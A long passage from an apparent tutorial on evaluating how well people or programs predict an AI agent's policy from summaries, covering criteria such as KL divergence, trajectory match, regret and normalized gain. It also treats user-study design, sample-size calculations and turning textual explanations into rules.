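This distance is 0 for a reader who knows the probabilities and 0.3 for one who is certain the robot will wait. For deterministic policies, its average is the share of wrong predictions. *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm* (2024) uses it to compare a recovered policy with an expert's, and shows that it is a stronger measure than those in several earlier papers.

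Another option is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which penalizes overconfidence more heavily:

$$\text{KL}(s) = \sum_a \pi^*(a \mid s) \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\hat{\pi}(a \mid s)}.$$

At the crossing, a reader who gives waiting a probability of 0.95 and one who gives it 0.45 both have a total variation distance of 0.25 from the robot's policy. Their KL divergences are 0.32 and 0.13, because the first reader comes closer to ruling out an action the robot often takes. If a reader gives zero probability to an action the agent sometimes takes, the divergence is infinite, so one overconfident answer can make the average infinite.

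An agent that can steer at any angle poses a similar problem, because hardly anyone will predict the exact angle. Gyevnar and Towers suggest offering people a limited set of actions to choose from. The alternatives then affect the score, since choosing between a gentle left turn and a sharp right one is much easier than choosing between two gentle left turns.

### Predicting a whole trip

Trajectory match is the share of trips in which the reader predicts every action correctly. For $N$ trips of $T$ steps, where $s_{i,t}$ is the state at step $t$ of trip $i$,

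$$\text{trajectory match} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{\pi}(s_{i,t}) = \pi^*(s_{i,t})\big].$$

If the 100 test states come from ten trips with one brake each, Reader A matches none of the trips. Reader B matches seven if its 15 mistakes all fall in three trips, and none if every trip contains at least one mistake.

This criterion suits people who need to anticipate a plan rather than a single move. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) taught people the policies of two simulated robots and asked them to give a robot's whole route in a new grid. Any optimal route counted as correct, so trajectory match can be combined with credit for ties. For random policies, the equivalent is to compare the probabilities of whole trajectories, as *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does.

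One weakness of trajectory match is that a wrong last step counts as much as a wrong first step. Scores also fall quickly as trips get longer. If a reader predicts each step correctly with probability $p$ and the errors are independent, the chance of getting all $T$ steps right is $p^T$. With 98% accuracy per step, the chance of getting 50 steps right is $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) does the reverse calculation, finding how long a task can be before the success rate falls to a given level $r$. Under the same assumptions, this length is $\ln r / \ln p$. A reader with 98% accuracy has an even chance of predicting 34 steps without an error. Raising accuracy to 99% about doubles the number of steps, to 69, so a small gain per step can matter a great deal over a whole trip.

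Real errors are rarely independent. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) found that language models reasoning step by step had an error rate of 8.9% after a mistake and 3.1% after a correct step. When errors cluster like this, more trips have no errors than the formula predicts for the same average accuracy. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 language models on chains of dependent software tasks. The models' completion rate for chains of 20 tasks was 33 percentage points higher than the product of their success rates on the individual tasks. Part of this gap may come from the design of the chains, since an efficient run could skip some of the earlier work.

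Neither study involved people predicting an agent, but the same arithmetic applies to them. A buyer who predicts a robot's steps with 98% accuracy makes an average of one mistake per 50 steps. If every 50-step trip contains exactly one mistake, the trajectory match is 0%. If all the mistakes fall in one trip out of 50, because the buyer misunderstands what the robot does at night, the trajectory match is 98%. Trajectory match can't be calculated from per-step accuracy alone, so someone who cares about whole trips should measure it directly.

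### What a wrong prediction costs

None of these criteria considers how much harm an error would do. Regret does, by measuring how much reward the agent would lose if it took the predicted action once and then went back to its own policy:

$$\text{regret}(s) = Q^{\pi^*}(s, \pi^*(s)) - Q^{\pi^*}(s, \hat{\pi}(s)).$$

Suppose that the 10 braking states are busy crossings, where the Q-value is 8 for waiting and −60 for going, and that an unnecessary stop has a regret of 0.5. Reader A misses 10 brakes with a regret of 68 each, for an average regret of 6.8 per state. Reader B predicts 15 unnecessary stops, for an average of 0.075. A's average regret is about 90 times B's.

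Regret can mislead when the agent makes mistakes. If the robot drives into a puddle and the reader predicts that it will go around, the predicted action gets more reward than the real one. The regret is then negative, so the reader scores better by overestimating the robot than by predicting it correctly. Regret alone is therefore a poor measure for finding an agent's weaknesses.

Regret concerns one decision at a time. The performance difference lemma connects it to the total reward that the reconstruction would earn if it controlled the robot for a whole trip. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of a policy over $T$ steps. For a deterministic agent and reader, the lemma states that

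$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat{\pi}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{s_t \sim \hat{\pi}} \Big[ Q_t^{\pi^*}(s_t, \pi^*(s_t)) - Q_t^{\pi^*}(s_t, \hat{\pi}(s_t)) \Big].$$

The expression in brackets is the regret at step $t$, where $Q_t^{\pi^*}$ counts the reward from that step to the end of the trip. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) gives a general version that also covers random policies, and credits the result to Howard (1960) and to Kakade and Langford (2002).

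To see why it holds, suppose the reconstruction controls the robot for the first few steps of a trip and the robot's own policy controls the rest. Letting the reconstruction control one more step changes the expected total by exactly the regret at that step. Adding up these changes as the reconstruction goes from controlling no steps to controlling all of them gives the whole difference.

A reconstruction's accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to its total reward, for two reasons. Some errors lose far more reward than others, and the lemma averages over the states that the reconstruction reaches, which may differ from those the robot reaches. If the reconstruction turns into an alley that the robot never enters, its total reward depends on what it does there, even if the test contained no alleys.

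Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how bad this can get. Suppose that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that the reconstruction errs in a share $\varepsilon$ of the states the agent visits. If $C(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of a policy over $T$ steps, then

$$C(\hat{\pi}) \leq C(\pi^*) + T^2 \varepsilon.$$

The probability of making at least one error during the trip is at most $T\varepsilon$. After an error, the reconstruction may be in unfamiliar states for the rest of the trip and lose up to 1 per step, or at most $T$ in total. The expected extra loss is therefore at most $T\varepsilon \times T = T^2\varepsilon$. Doubling the length of the trip quadruples this limit. With one error per 1,000 steps, it rises from 2.5 over 50 steps to 10 over 100 steps.

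With 98% accuracy and 50 steps, the limit is 50 failed steps, which is the whole trip. A reconstruction can do this badly if it is wrong only on the first step, where it drives onto a road it can't leave. It would be right in the other 49 states on the robot's usual route, so its accuracy on that route is 98%, yet it fails for the entire trip.

The limit on the extra cost is lower if the agent can recover from mistakes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that if no single error adds more than $u$ to the cost, the extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$, which grows only in proportion to the length of the trip. Here $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in the states that the reconstruction itself reaches. If a wrong turn never adds more than 3 and this error rate is again one in 1,000, the limit is 0.15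 over 50 steps and 0.3 over 100. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) finds, in a simple model of agents on long tasks, that success depends mainly on how often they detect and repair their errors.

Later work has refined the 2010 result, but accuracy is still not a safe guide to reward. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no learning method can avoid quadratic growth in every case. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) found that imitating a deterministic agent leads to only linear growth, provided that the learner uses the same rule at every step and trains with the logarithmic loss, which penalizes it for giving a low probability to the actions it was shown. But *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that errors can grow exponentially with the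 length of the task when actions vary continuously, as steering angles do. These papers are about how well a learner can do with a given number of demonstrations. When only a buyer's accuracy score is known, the original limit still applies, and Foster and colleagues note that it is tight even in a world with three states.

In *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, Mu, Shen and Shu (2026) give a practical example of how accuracy and success can diverge. They trained a language model to do small tasks on web pages, then changed only how the program presented the pages and the available actions, leaving the best action in every state the same. The model's choices before and after each change can be compared as if one policy were a reconstruction of the other.

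| Change in presentation | States with the same top choice as before | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 85.0% |
| Actions shown as a list | 90.8% | 86.0% |
| Action codes permuted | 74.7% | 67.6% |
| Action codes shifted | 72.3% | 57.1% |
| Action codes reversed | 70.0% | 68.2% |
| Order of information reversed | 48.0% | 19.2% |

Large differences in agreement go with large differences in success, but smaller differences in agreement don't track success. The model changed its choice in 9.2% of states without becoming less successful. With reversed codes, it matched its earlier choices slightly less often than with shifted codes but succeeded 11 points more often.

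Mu and colleagues also give a version of the lemma for random policies. It applies when the agent's policy is the best one for an objective that combines reward with a penalty, of strength $\tau$, for departing from a reference policy. The loss is then

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat{\pi}) = \frac{\tau}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \hat{\pi}} \sum_a \hat{\pi}(a \mid s) \log \frac{\hat{\pi}(a \mid s)}{\pi^*(a \mid s)},$$

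where $J$ includes the penalty and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The sum is a KL divergence with the two policies swapped, so what costs most is giving a high probability to actions that the agent hardly ever takes. Under these conditions, a distance between probabilities translates exactly into lost reward, provided that one measures it in the states the reconstruction reaches.

### Equal reward, different behavior

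The value difference, $|J(\pi^*) - J(\hat{\pi})|$, directly measures the total effect of the errors. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prefer this kind of measure to counting mismatched actions, because a mismatch in a single state can make a task fail. But they point out that computing the value difference requires knowing the true reward, and that it can be zero for two policies that behave differently.

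Lage and colleagues reported both accuracy and value difference because each of their two ways of choosing examples favors one of these measures. In Pac-Man, for instance, the imitation reader had higher accuracy, but the value difference was similar for both readers.

Accuracy and value differ most clearly in the HIV reconstruction mentioned earlier, where the imitation reader got few treatments right but nearly matched the agent's total reward. Lage and colleagues don't explain this, but the lemma suggests two possibilities. The wrong treatments may have been almost as good as the right ones, or the reader may have made its serious errors in conditions that its own simulated patients rarely reached. Lage and colleagues also calculated value using the 100 clusters of patients' conditions, but calculated the imitation reader's accuracy using the original measurements. This probably made little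 difference, since choosing the most common treatment in each cluster matched the agent more than 95% of the time.

A small value difference would reassure a hospital that wanted to know whether the reconstructed policy treats patients well, but it wouldn't help a nurse predict which drug to prepare next, because two different drugs can earn the same reward. The reward may also leave out something that matters to the person making the prediction. If the delivery robot can reach a customer in 20 steps by passing either a school or a park, both routes earn the same reward. A buyer who always predicts the park when the robot passes the school is wrong every time, yet the value difference is zero.

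Gains and losses can also cancel out. A reconstruction that gains 5 by avoiding puddles the robot enters, but loses 5 by taking unnecessary detours, has a value difference of zero. Regret for individual states would reveal both errors. It is also easier to use with people, because a value difference requires predictions for every state the reconstruction might reach, which is more than anyone can give.

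### What the reader would score without the summary

A score measures how well someone can predict the agent, but not how much of that ability came from the summary. Three baselines help to isolate the summary's contribution, and they can give quite different results.

Random guessing is the easiest baseline to calculate and to beat. Its expected accuracy is $1/m$ with $m$ actions, or 50% in the forward-and-brake example. Always predicting the agent's most common action scores 90% in the same example, so A's result is unremarkable.

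These two baselines can differ even in a carefully balanced test. On the nine HIV states that Lage and colleagues showed to people, random guessing scores 0.25, but at least one of the four treatments must be correct three or more times, so always choosing that treatment would score at least 0.33. People who saw the summary chosen for reward inference also averaged 0.33. They may still have learned something, since they had no way of knowing which treatment was most common in the test, but the comparison makes their lead over guessing less impressive.

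The most informative baseline is the same reader's score without the summary. A reader can predict from common sense that a delivery robot will brake for a child, and baselines that guess at random or always pick the most common action don't account for this. The effect can be large. Poché and colleagues tested language models without giving them examples or explanations. The text classifier was wrong on half the test cases, so a model that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. The models scored above 0.7, so they must have predicted at least 40% of the classifier's errors. Perhaps the same texts are hard to classify for both the models and the classifier. Poché and colleagues recommend including extra cases where the classifier is wrong, because those reveal more about the particular system.

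*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares the F1 scores of two models trained on the same data, one with explanations and one without. This comparison is less straightforward for programs that reconstruct policies. The Gaussian random field can't make predictions without examples, so its baseline has to be a random summary, and Lage and colleagues plotted results for such summaries. They did not describe a group without a summary in their study with people, so the study doesn't show how much of people's accuracy came from the examples.

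A difference of ten points means more when the baseline is 85% than when it is 30%, because there is less room for improvement. The normalized gain adjusts for this by expressing the improvement as a share of the largest one possible:

$$g = \frac{\text{score with summary} - \text{score without summary}}{1 - \text{score without summary}}.$$

Suppose Reader B would have predicted the agent's action correctly in 60 of the 100 states without seeing any clips. The clips raised this to 85, so $g = (0.85 - 0.60)/(1 - 0.60) = 0.625$, meaning B made 62.5% fewer errors. If A would have answered "forward" every time anyway, A's gain is 0. A one-sided summary that lowered B's score from 60% to 50% would have a gain of −0.25.

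The formula is the same as for Cohen's kappa, except that the reader's score without a summary replaces chance agreement. Mayne and colleagues use this formula to evaluate language models' explanations of their own answers. The explanations improved other models' predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or normalized gains of 11% to 37%.

Normalized gains become unstable when the baseline is high. With a baseline of 60%, one more correct answer out of 100 adds 0.025 to the gain, but with a baseline of 95% it adds 0.2. Averaging individual readers' gains can therefore be misleading, and it is safer to average the scores first and then calculate the gain. Suppose a summary lowers one reader's score from 90% to 80% and raises another's from 50% to 90%. Their gains are −1 and 0.8, which average −0.1, but their average score rose from 70% to 85%, which is a gain of 0.5.

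When the agent acts at random, the gain cannot reach 1 because nobody can predict every action. Mayne and colleagues estimated the highest possible gain for two models by asking them the same questions repeatedly. Qwen3-32B had a gain of 35.6% out of a possible 77.8%, and Gemma-3-27B had 34.9% out of a possible 91.0%. The gains are almost equal, but Qwen3-32B achieved 46% of its possible gain and Gemma-3-27B achieved 38%.

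### Which criterion to use

The right criterion depends on what the reader needs the predictions for. Whichever one the vendor chooses, it is worth also using it to score a reader who hasn't seen the summary, and reporting that score.

| Purpose | Criterion | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating how often someone will be right in daily use | Accuracy weighted by how often each state occurs | Always giving the commonest answer can score highly |
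| Checking whether someone can tell when the agent takes each action | Balanced accuracy or Cohen's kappa | A few rare states can dominate balanced accuracy, and kappa depends on the mix of states |
| Testing knowledge of the agent's goals | Credit for any equally good action | Hides the agent's habits |
| Predicting an agent that acts at random | Total variation distance or KL divergence | The reader has to give probabilities |
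| Anticipating a whole route or plan | Trajectory match | One wrong step fails the whole trip |
| Finding the most harmful misunderstandings | Regret | Rewards a reader for overestimating a flawed agent |
| Deciding whether the reconstruction could replace the agent | Value difference | Different behavior can earn the same reward |
| Measuring what the summary taught the reader | Normalized gain | Unstable when the reader already predicts well |

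## Running the test with people

People bring prior knowledge to the test, and they sometimes misread the instructions or stop paying attention. A study with people therefore needs precautions that a simulation does not.

### The procedure

Suppose the vendor wants to find out how well the six clips work on ordinary buyers. These steps combine the practice of several studies:

1. Disguise familiar objects. Someone who sees mud may predict a detour from common sense, whatever the clips show. Narayan therefore drew mud as yellow squares and recharging stations as green hexagons.
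2. Explain the task, including which actions the robot can take and what it can perceive. The instructions should make clear that the right answer is what the robot does, even if it ought to do something else.
3. Check comprehension with a short quiz. Without one, a low score could mean that people misunderstood the rules rather than that the summary was bad.
4. Show the summary. If the clips stay on the screen during the test, the score measures how well people generalize from them. If the clips disappear, it also measures memory.
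5. Ask for predictions in situations that the summary leaves out, and don't reveal which answers are right. Otherwise, people learn about the robot from the test as well as from the clips.
6. Record how confident people are in each answer. This helps to tell knowledge from lucky guesses, and it shows which mistakes people would act on without hesitation.
7. Ask people how they decided. Their answers can show that they generalized in a way the vendor didn't expect. It is best to ask at the end, because having to explain one prediction may change how someone makes the next.

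The vendor should also assign buyers to summaries at random and give one group no clips at all, as Gyevnar and Towers recommend.

Asking people how confident they are can't replace measuring how accurately they predict an agent's actions. In *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods* (2024), 26 people taught a simulated robot to navigate a grid. After each round of teaching, some of them watched examples of what the robot had learned. By the end, they predicted an average of 4.0 out of five actions correctly, compared with 3.3 for the others, but they were no more certain of their predictions overall. In the 2024 study by Lee and colleagues, quizzes and extra demonstrations also improved people's predictions without raising their ratings of their own understanding.

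The order of the questions matters too. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), participants learned their accuracy before rating the summaries. Someone who has just heard they did badly may rate a summary lower for that reason.

### What disguises do to people's reasoning

Disguising the objects in a game can change how people reason as well as what they know. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) asked people to play a game where they had to fetch a key and reach a door without touching enemies or spikes. The instructions didn't mention the goal, but nearly everyone went for the key first. When plain colored blocks replaced the objects, only 42 of 120 players reached the key before the door, and the average time to finish rose from 1.8 to 4.3 minutes. Dubey and colleagues conclude that people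 who can't recognize the objects can't infer what the game rewards.

Players could still rely on resemblance. In another version, random textures hid which surfaces players could walk on or climb, and people took 4.7 minutes on average. When every platform and ladder also looked different from the others, the average rose to 7.6 minutes. Disguises may therefore push people from inferring rewards toward imitation, which is a problem if the aim is to find out which they naturally use.

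Lee and colleagues reduced this problem by telling people which features affected the robot's reward, but not by how much. The vendor could instead show buyers undisguised streets in the test, since they will eventually meet the robot among real mud and cars. A group that hasn't seen the clips would then need to predict what the robot does on the same streets, as a baseline.

### Choosing or drawing an answer

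Lage and colleagues had people predict each action by choosing it from a menu. This is quick, so one person can answer many questions, and it matches the definition of reconstruction accuracy exactly. But people can get a single move right for the wrong reason. If a robot turns left to avoid mud, a person who thinks it always keeps left will also predict the turn.

Choosing among whole trajectories tests whether people can anticipate a longer plan. Huang and colleagues offered four trajectories per question. *CausalXRL* (2026) describes a strategy game in which people chose among eight plans, so a random guess had a 12.5% chance of being right. The difficulty also depends on the wrong options. One plan was to build ranged units and another was to build both ranged and light units, so if the agent built both, someone who foresaw only the ranged units got no credit.

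Narayan and Lee et al. both asked people to give the robot's whole route. With four directions, there are more than a million ways to make ten moves, so guessing rarely works. Whole routes also help explain mistakes. Narayan found that two different wrong routes through the mud in one of Lee et al.'s studies fit the same false belief, that the robot's penalty for mud is smaller than its penalty for two steps. Having people choose single moves from a menu could have hidden this. But giving a whole route takes longer and requires careful planning, so someone who knows how the robot's routes are scored can still get it wrong.

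### The HIV and grid study

Lage and colleagues ran the test in 2019 with 147 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They used the HIV simulator and the colored grid but left out Pac-Man, because people were more likely to have expectations about it. Each person saw one summary, chosen either for the imitation reader or for the reader that infers rewards.

The HIV summaries showed 12 states as bar charts of six blood tests, each labeled with the agent's treatment. Lage and colleagues disguised the names of the disease, the drugs and the tests. The grid summaries used arrows on the board to show the agent's moves from 24 tiles. After passing a quiz, people saw the summary, made three practice predictions and then predicted nine more actions, with the summary still beside the questions. They earned $1.50, plus up to $1 depending on how well they did.

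| | HIV | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of people with the imitation summary | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Accuracy of people with the reward-inference summary | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Random guessing | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Imitation program with its own summary | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Reward-inferring program with its own summary | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| People who described imitation | 78% | 15% |
| People who described inferring rewards | 1 person | 27% |

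For HIV, people with the imitation summary got about one more answer right out of nine ($p < 0.001$). The published test statistic implies that a randomly chosen person with the imitation summary would do better than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 75% of the time, counting ties as half. Most people said they looked for the most similar chart in the summary, so the result agrees with the simulations, in which imitators do best with a summary chosen for imitation.

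However, the better match helped people only about a third as much as it helped the imitation program on the same nine states. Lage and colleagues had picked those states partly because matching helped the programs there.

In the grid, the two summaries led to almost the same accuracy, but people's scores varied greatly with how they said they had reasoned. The 20 people who described inferring rewards averaged 0.66, and the 11 who described imitation averaged 0.27 ($p < 0.001$). The rest gave answers too vague to classify, and the overall averages imply that this group also scored about 0.27.

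This comparison doesn't prove that inferring rewards caused the higher scores, because people chose their own way of reasoning. Those who inferred rewards may have been more attentive in general. People may also find it easier to describe their reasoning clearly once they understand what the agent is doing.

Lage and colleagues found no difference between the summaries among people who inferred rewards, whereas the program that infers rewards scored 1.00 with its own summary and 0.22 with the other. Twenty people are too few to rule out a difference, but people may depend less on having a summary that matches how they infer rewards, perhaps because many of them settled on the simple idea that the agent takes the shortest route to a blue tile and stops there. Scattered arrows can suggest this about as well as connected trajectories. The program instead has to estimate a value for each of the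 five colors.

### Why people scored lower than the programs

People often used features that the agent ignores. Lage and colleagues told participants that the grid agent navigates only by the color of the tiles, but some still thought it was heading for the center of the screen. Others copied the arrows on neighboring tiles, or avoided any move that would cross a path already on the board. With the HIV charts, some people compared the heights of the bars, while others looked for a similar overall shape. People who matched by shape would see two charts with the same shape but different heights as alike, but the program treats them as different because it compares the six measurements themselves.

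People also can't process as much information. A summary of 12 charts with six bars each gives them 72 bars to compare with every new patient. In the grid, people who thought only about the shortest route to a blue tile may have overlooked tiles worth −10 or −100 that the agent would go around.

Some of these habits may have helped, as Lage and colleagues suggest. In the grid, people did better than the programs with mismatched summaries, which scored 0.11 and 0.22. Position doesn't affect the agent's decisions, but the agent often heads for the same place from neighboring tiles, so copying a nearby arrow can give the right answer. Researchers could check these explanations by giving the imitation program the features that people mentioned and seeing whether it then makes the same mistakes.

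### When people imitate and when they infer rewards

Narayan's thesis, finished in May 2025 and posted online in August 2026, examined people's reasoning in more detail. Thirty-nine people learned the policies of two robots in grid worlds, a taxi that delivers a package and a robot that can pick up a skateboard to move with less effort. Everyone saw the same demonstrations and took quizzes about the same situations, with feedback on wrong answers. The control group only predicted the robot's routes. A second group also explained its predictions, and a third explained and corrected a wrong route before giving its own.

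Two coders sorted 363 explanations by type. They agreed on 78% of the 72 explanations that both read (Cohen's kappa 0.63). Of the 25 people who had to explain their reasoning, 15 reasoned mostly about rewards, for instance by weighing the value of a recharging station against the extra distance. They predicted the robots' routes better than most of the others. Only two people mainly imitated, so the study provides little evidence about how well imitation works.

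These results seem to conflict with those from the HIV task, where nearly everyone who described a method described imitation. Differences between the tasks could explain this. In a grid, people can see where each move leads, so once they have guessed the robot's goal, they can plan a route to it. Few people can foresee what a disguised drug will do to six unnamed blood tests, and Lage and colleagues had expected this to make reward inference harder. In their colored grid, more people described inferring rewards than imitating, which is consistent with this explanation.

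But the studies differ in other ways. Narayan's lessons taught the tradeoffs between rewards step by step, which may have encouraged people to think about rewards. The control group gave no explanations, and its members may have reasoned differently.

Research supports the idea that people learn from others by both imitation and inference. In *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain* (2017), people watched two agents choose among slot machines that paid out different foods. One agent shared the observer's tastes and the other didn't, so copying could lead to the wrong food. A model that infers what each machine pays out fitted people's own choices better than a model that imitates the agents. *A Neuro-computational Account of Arbitration between Choice Imitation and Goal Emulation* (2020) describes how the brain selects between these strategies in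 a given situation.

People's descriptions of their own reasoning may be inaccurate, and in the grid most were too vague to use. Levy, Roberts-Gaal and Cushman (2025), in *No Evidence for Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Social Learning Strategies*, identified strategies from people's choices instead. In their fishing game, a mentor knows which fish is valuable and picks the better of two available boats. The mentor takes a boat with a 20% chance of catching that fish, then one with an 80% chance, then the 20% boat again, each time because the other boat has no chance of catching it.

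The participant then chooses between the 20% boat and the 80% boat. An imitator takes the 20% boat, which the mentor chose most often and most recently, while someone who has worked out which fish is valuable takes the 80% boat. A mixture of inferring the mentor's goal and copying the mentor's last choice best explained the choices of all 226 people. Raising the reward tenfold did not noticeably change the mixture.

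The vendor could include similar questions in the robot test. Suppose buyers have seen the two mud clips from earlier. A test street looks almost the same as the one where the robot takes a two-step detour, but a parked van makes the detour six steps long. A buyer who goes by appearance will predict that the robot goes around, while one who has inferred how far the robot will go to avoid mud will predict that it drives through. With several such streets, the vendor could tell which method each buyer mostly uses.

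### Testing again the next day

A buyer may need to predict the robot's behavior long after watching the clips, so Narayan invited people back 24 to 36 hours later for a second test, and 30 of the 39 returned. How people had practiced did not significantly affect the number of correct routes on the first test ($p = 0.53$) or the second ($p = 0.87$).

On average, the two groups that wrote explanations improved between the tests and the control group got slightly worse. Narayan sees this as a sign that explaining helps people remember a policy. But the changes did not differ significantly between the groups ($p = 0.59$), and better memory is a more natural explanation for a smaller decline than for an improvement. Practice could also have raised scores. Five of the 13 people who explained only their own predictions did not come back, compared with two of the 14 in the control group. If the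 least interested people dropped out, those who remained may not be typical.

To measure forgetting, the vendor could divide the test streets into two equally difficult sets. Half the buyers would get the first set immediately and the second a day later, and the other half would get them in the opposite order. The comparison should include only buyers who took both tests.

### How many people to recruit

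Suppose the vendor expects one set of clips to lead to an accuracy of 0.45 and another to 0.33, as in the HIV study. Each buyer sees one set and answers $q$ questions. If all buyers in a group are equally likely to answer any question correctly, the number needed per group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} \cdot \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{q}.$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two expected accuracies. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual significance threshold of 0.05, and the 0.84 to a power of 80%, meaning that the study has an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With nine questions,

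$$n = \frac{7.84}{0.12^2} \cdot \frac{0.2475 + 0.2211}{9} \approx 28.3,$$

so the vendor needs 29 buyers per group. Detecting half the difference, 0.45 against 0.39, would take about 118 per group.

In reality, some people are better at the task than others. If $\tau$ is the standard deviation of people's underlying accuracy within a group, each group adds $\tau^2(1 - 1/q)$ to the second fraction. With $\tau = 0.15$, the vendor needs 51 buyers per group instead of 29. Adding questions helps less when people differ, because it makes each person's score more precise but doesn't reduce the differences between people. Doubling the test to 18 questions would cut the buyers needed per group from 29 to 15 if everyone were equally able, but only from 51 to 38 with $\tau = 0.15$.

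In the grid study, the gap between the people who described inferring rewards and everyone else implies that $\tau$ was about 0.17 or more. With that much variation and about 37 people per group, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least 0.15. So it could easily have missed an advantage as large as the one for HIV.

Showing each person both summaries removes much of the variation between people. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* used this design with 20 participants. If every buyer gained equally from the better clips, fewer than 30 buyers in total would be enough to detect a difference of 0.12. But Huang and colleagues avoided this design because what people learn from one set of examples affects how they respond to another set about the same agent. The vendor would therefore need two robots with different but equally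 predictable policies, and would need to vary which robot and which type of summary came first.

Recruiting more people than the formula requires is also wise. Levy and colleagues calculated that they needed 240 participants and recruited 300, but had only 226 left after exclusions and a server fault. Narayan had 12 to 14 people per group and estimates that a future study would need at least 20, and perhaps as many as 40.

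### Signs of a failed study

If nearly everyone scores close to chance or close to the maximum, the test can't show whether one summary is better than another. People who watched examples of what their robot had learned correctly predicted its destination in 4.8 out of five cases, which left almost no room for a better explanation to help. Narayan suspects both problems occurred in the same study, with scores too high for the taxi and too low for the skateboard. A pilot with a few people can reveal either problem before the main study.

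Careless answers are another warning sign. When Lage and colleagues asked how people had predicted the HIV treatments, one participant wrote that they had basically given up, and another defined deontological ethics. Random answers bring all averages closer to chance and make real differences harder to detect. If 16% of the answers in the vendor's study came from people or programs that guessed, the number needed per group would rise from 29 to about 44, even if participants did not otherwise differ in ability.

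That percentage comes from Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), which reports on a study by the recruitment company Prolific. Prolific's detection tool flagged about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk as possibly written by a chatbot, but fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 other companies. Prolific has a financial interest in the result, and outside researchers can't check the tool. The flagged answers were poor and probably came from simple scripts. When the researchers had three chatbots take the survey, the chatbots did better than people on nearly every measure. A comprehension quiz would therefore catch many scripts and careless people but not a capable chatbot, whose answers could make a summary look more helpful to people than it is.

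The vendor should exclude people for failing the quiz or an attention question, not for scoring badly on the test. Levy and colleagues removed 25 people whose accuracy suggested they were answering at random, which is reasonable in a game where anyone who pays attention should do better than chance. In a test of summaries, an attentive person may score at chance because the summary is bad, and removing that person would hide the problem. The vendor should also state how many people it excluded. Lage and colleagues recruited 39 people for one of the grid groups, but their statistical test lists 37.

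Results are also hard to interpret when groups see summaries of different lengths. If one group sees six clips and another sees ten, the second may do better simply because it saw more of the robot. Lee and colleagues gave all groups in their 2022 study the same number of demonstrations, and in 2024 they matched the median number of demonstrations and quizzes combined. Viewing time can still differ between groups. In the 2022 study, people watched each demonstration 1.23 times on average with one selection method and 1.15 times with the other. Recording viewing time lets researchers check whether it explains a difference in scores.

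A study that makes many comparisons will probably find a significant result by chance. If the summaries have no effect, 20 independent comparisons have a 64% chance of producing at least one result with $p < 0.05$. A study can easily reach 20 by comparing several summaries on accuracy, confidence, speed and ratings, and then splitting the results by difficulty or by how people reasoned. The vendor should choose one main comparison before collecting any data, and treat the others as ideas to test in a new study. Levy and colleagues registered their sample size, exclusion rules and main analysis in advance, so readers can check that these choices were not made to suit the results.

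## Testing explanations given in words

The vendor could replace the six clips with a paragraph: "The robot waits at crossings until no car is moving. It goes around mud if the detour is short, and otherwise drives through." The test hardly changes, because the buyer still predicts what the robot does on streets the paragraph doesn't describe.

A paragraph can cover many more situations than six clips, because its writer has already done some of the generalizing. But it may not be true. The clips show things the robot really did, even if they give a one-sided picture, while a sentence such as "the robot always avoids mud" can be false, and a buyer who has only the text can't check it. A sentence can also be too vague to test, since the buyer doesn't know how long a "short" detour is. If buyers predict badly, the text may be wrong or they may have misunderstood it. One way to find out which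 is to apply the text literally, without people in the test.

### Converting text into rules

*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, from January 2026, does this for agents in four simulations. The agents land a spacecraft, drive a car up a hill, balance a pole on a cart and tilt the antennas of a mobile phone network. The method works as follows:

1. Record about 10,000 steps of the agent's behavior.
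2. Divide each feature of a state into levels, such as "low" and "high", at the values that best separate the agent's actions.
3. For each action, sort the states in which the agent took it into groups of similar states. Drop the rarest states in each group, and keep the levels that all the others share. These levels form one condition.
4. Write out the conditions with a template, in sentences like "I do this when speed is low and position is high."
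5. Turn each condition back into a rule that predicts the action.

Several rules can apply to the same state, so each one gets a weight. If $N_c$ recorded states meet condition $c$, and the agent took action $a$ in $N_{c,a}$ of them, the best-performing weight was $N_{c,a}/N_c$. The predicted action is the one whose matching rules have the largest total weight:

$$\hat{\pi}(s) = \arg\max_a \sum_{c \in C_a} \mathbf{1}[s \text{ meets } c]\, \frac{N_{c,a}}{N_c},$$

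where $C_a$ is the set of conditions listed for action $a$. If a state meets no condition, the method uses the nearest one.

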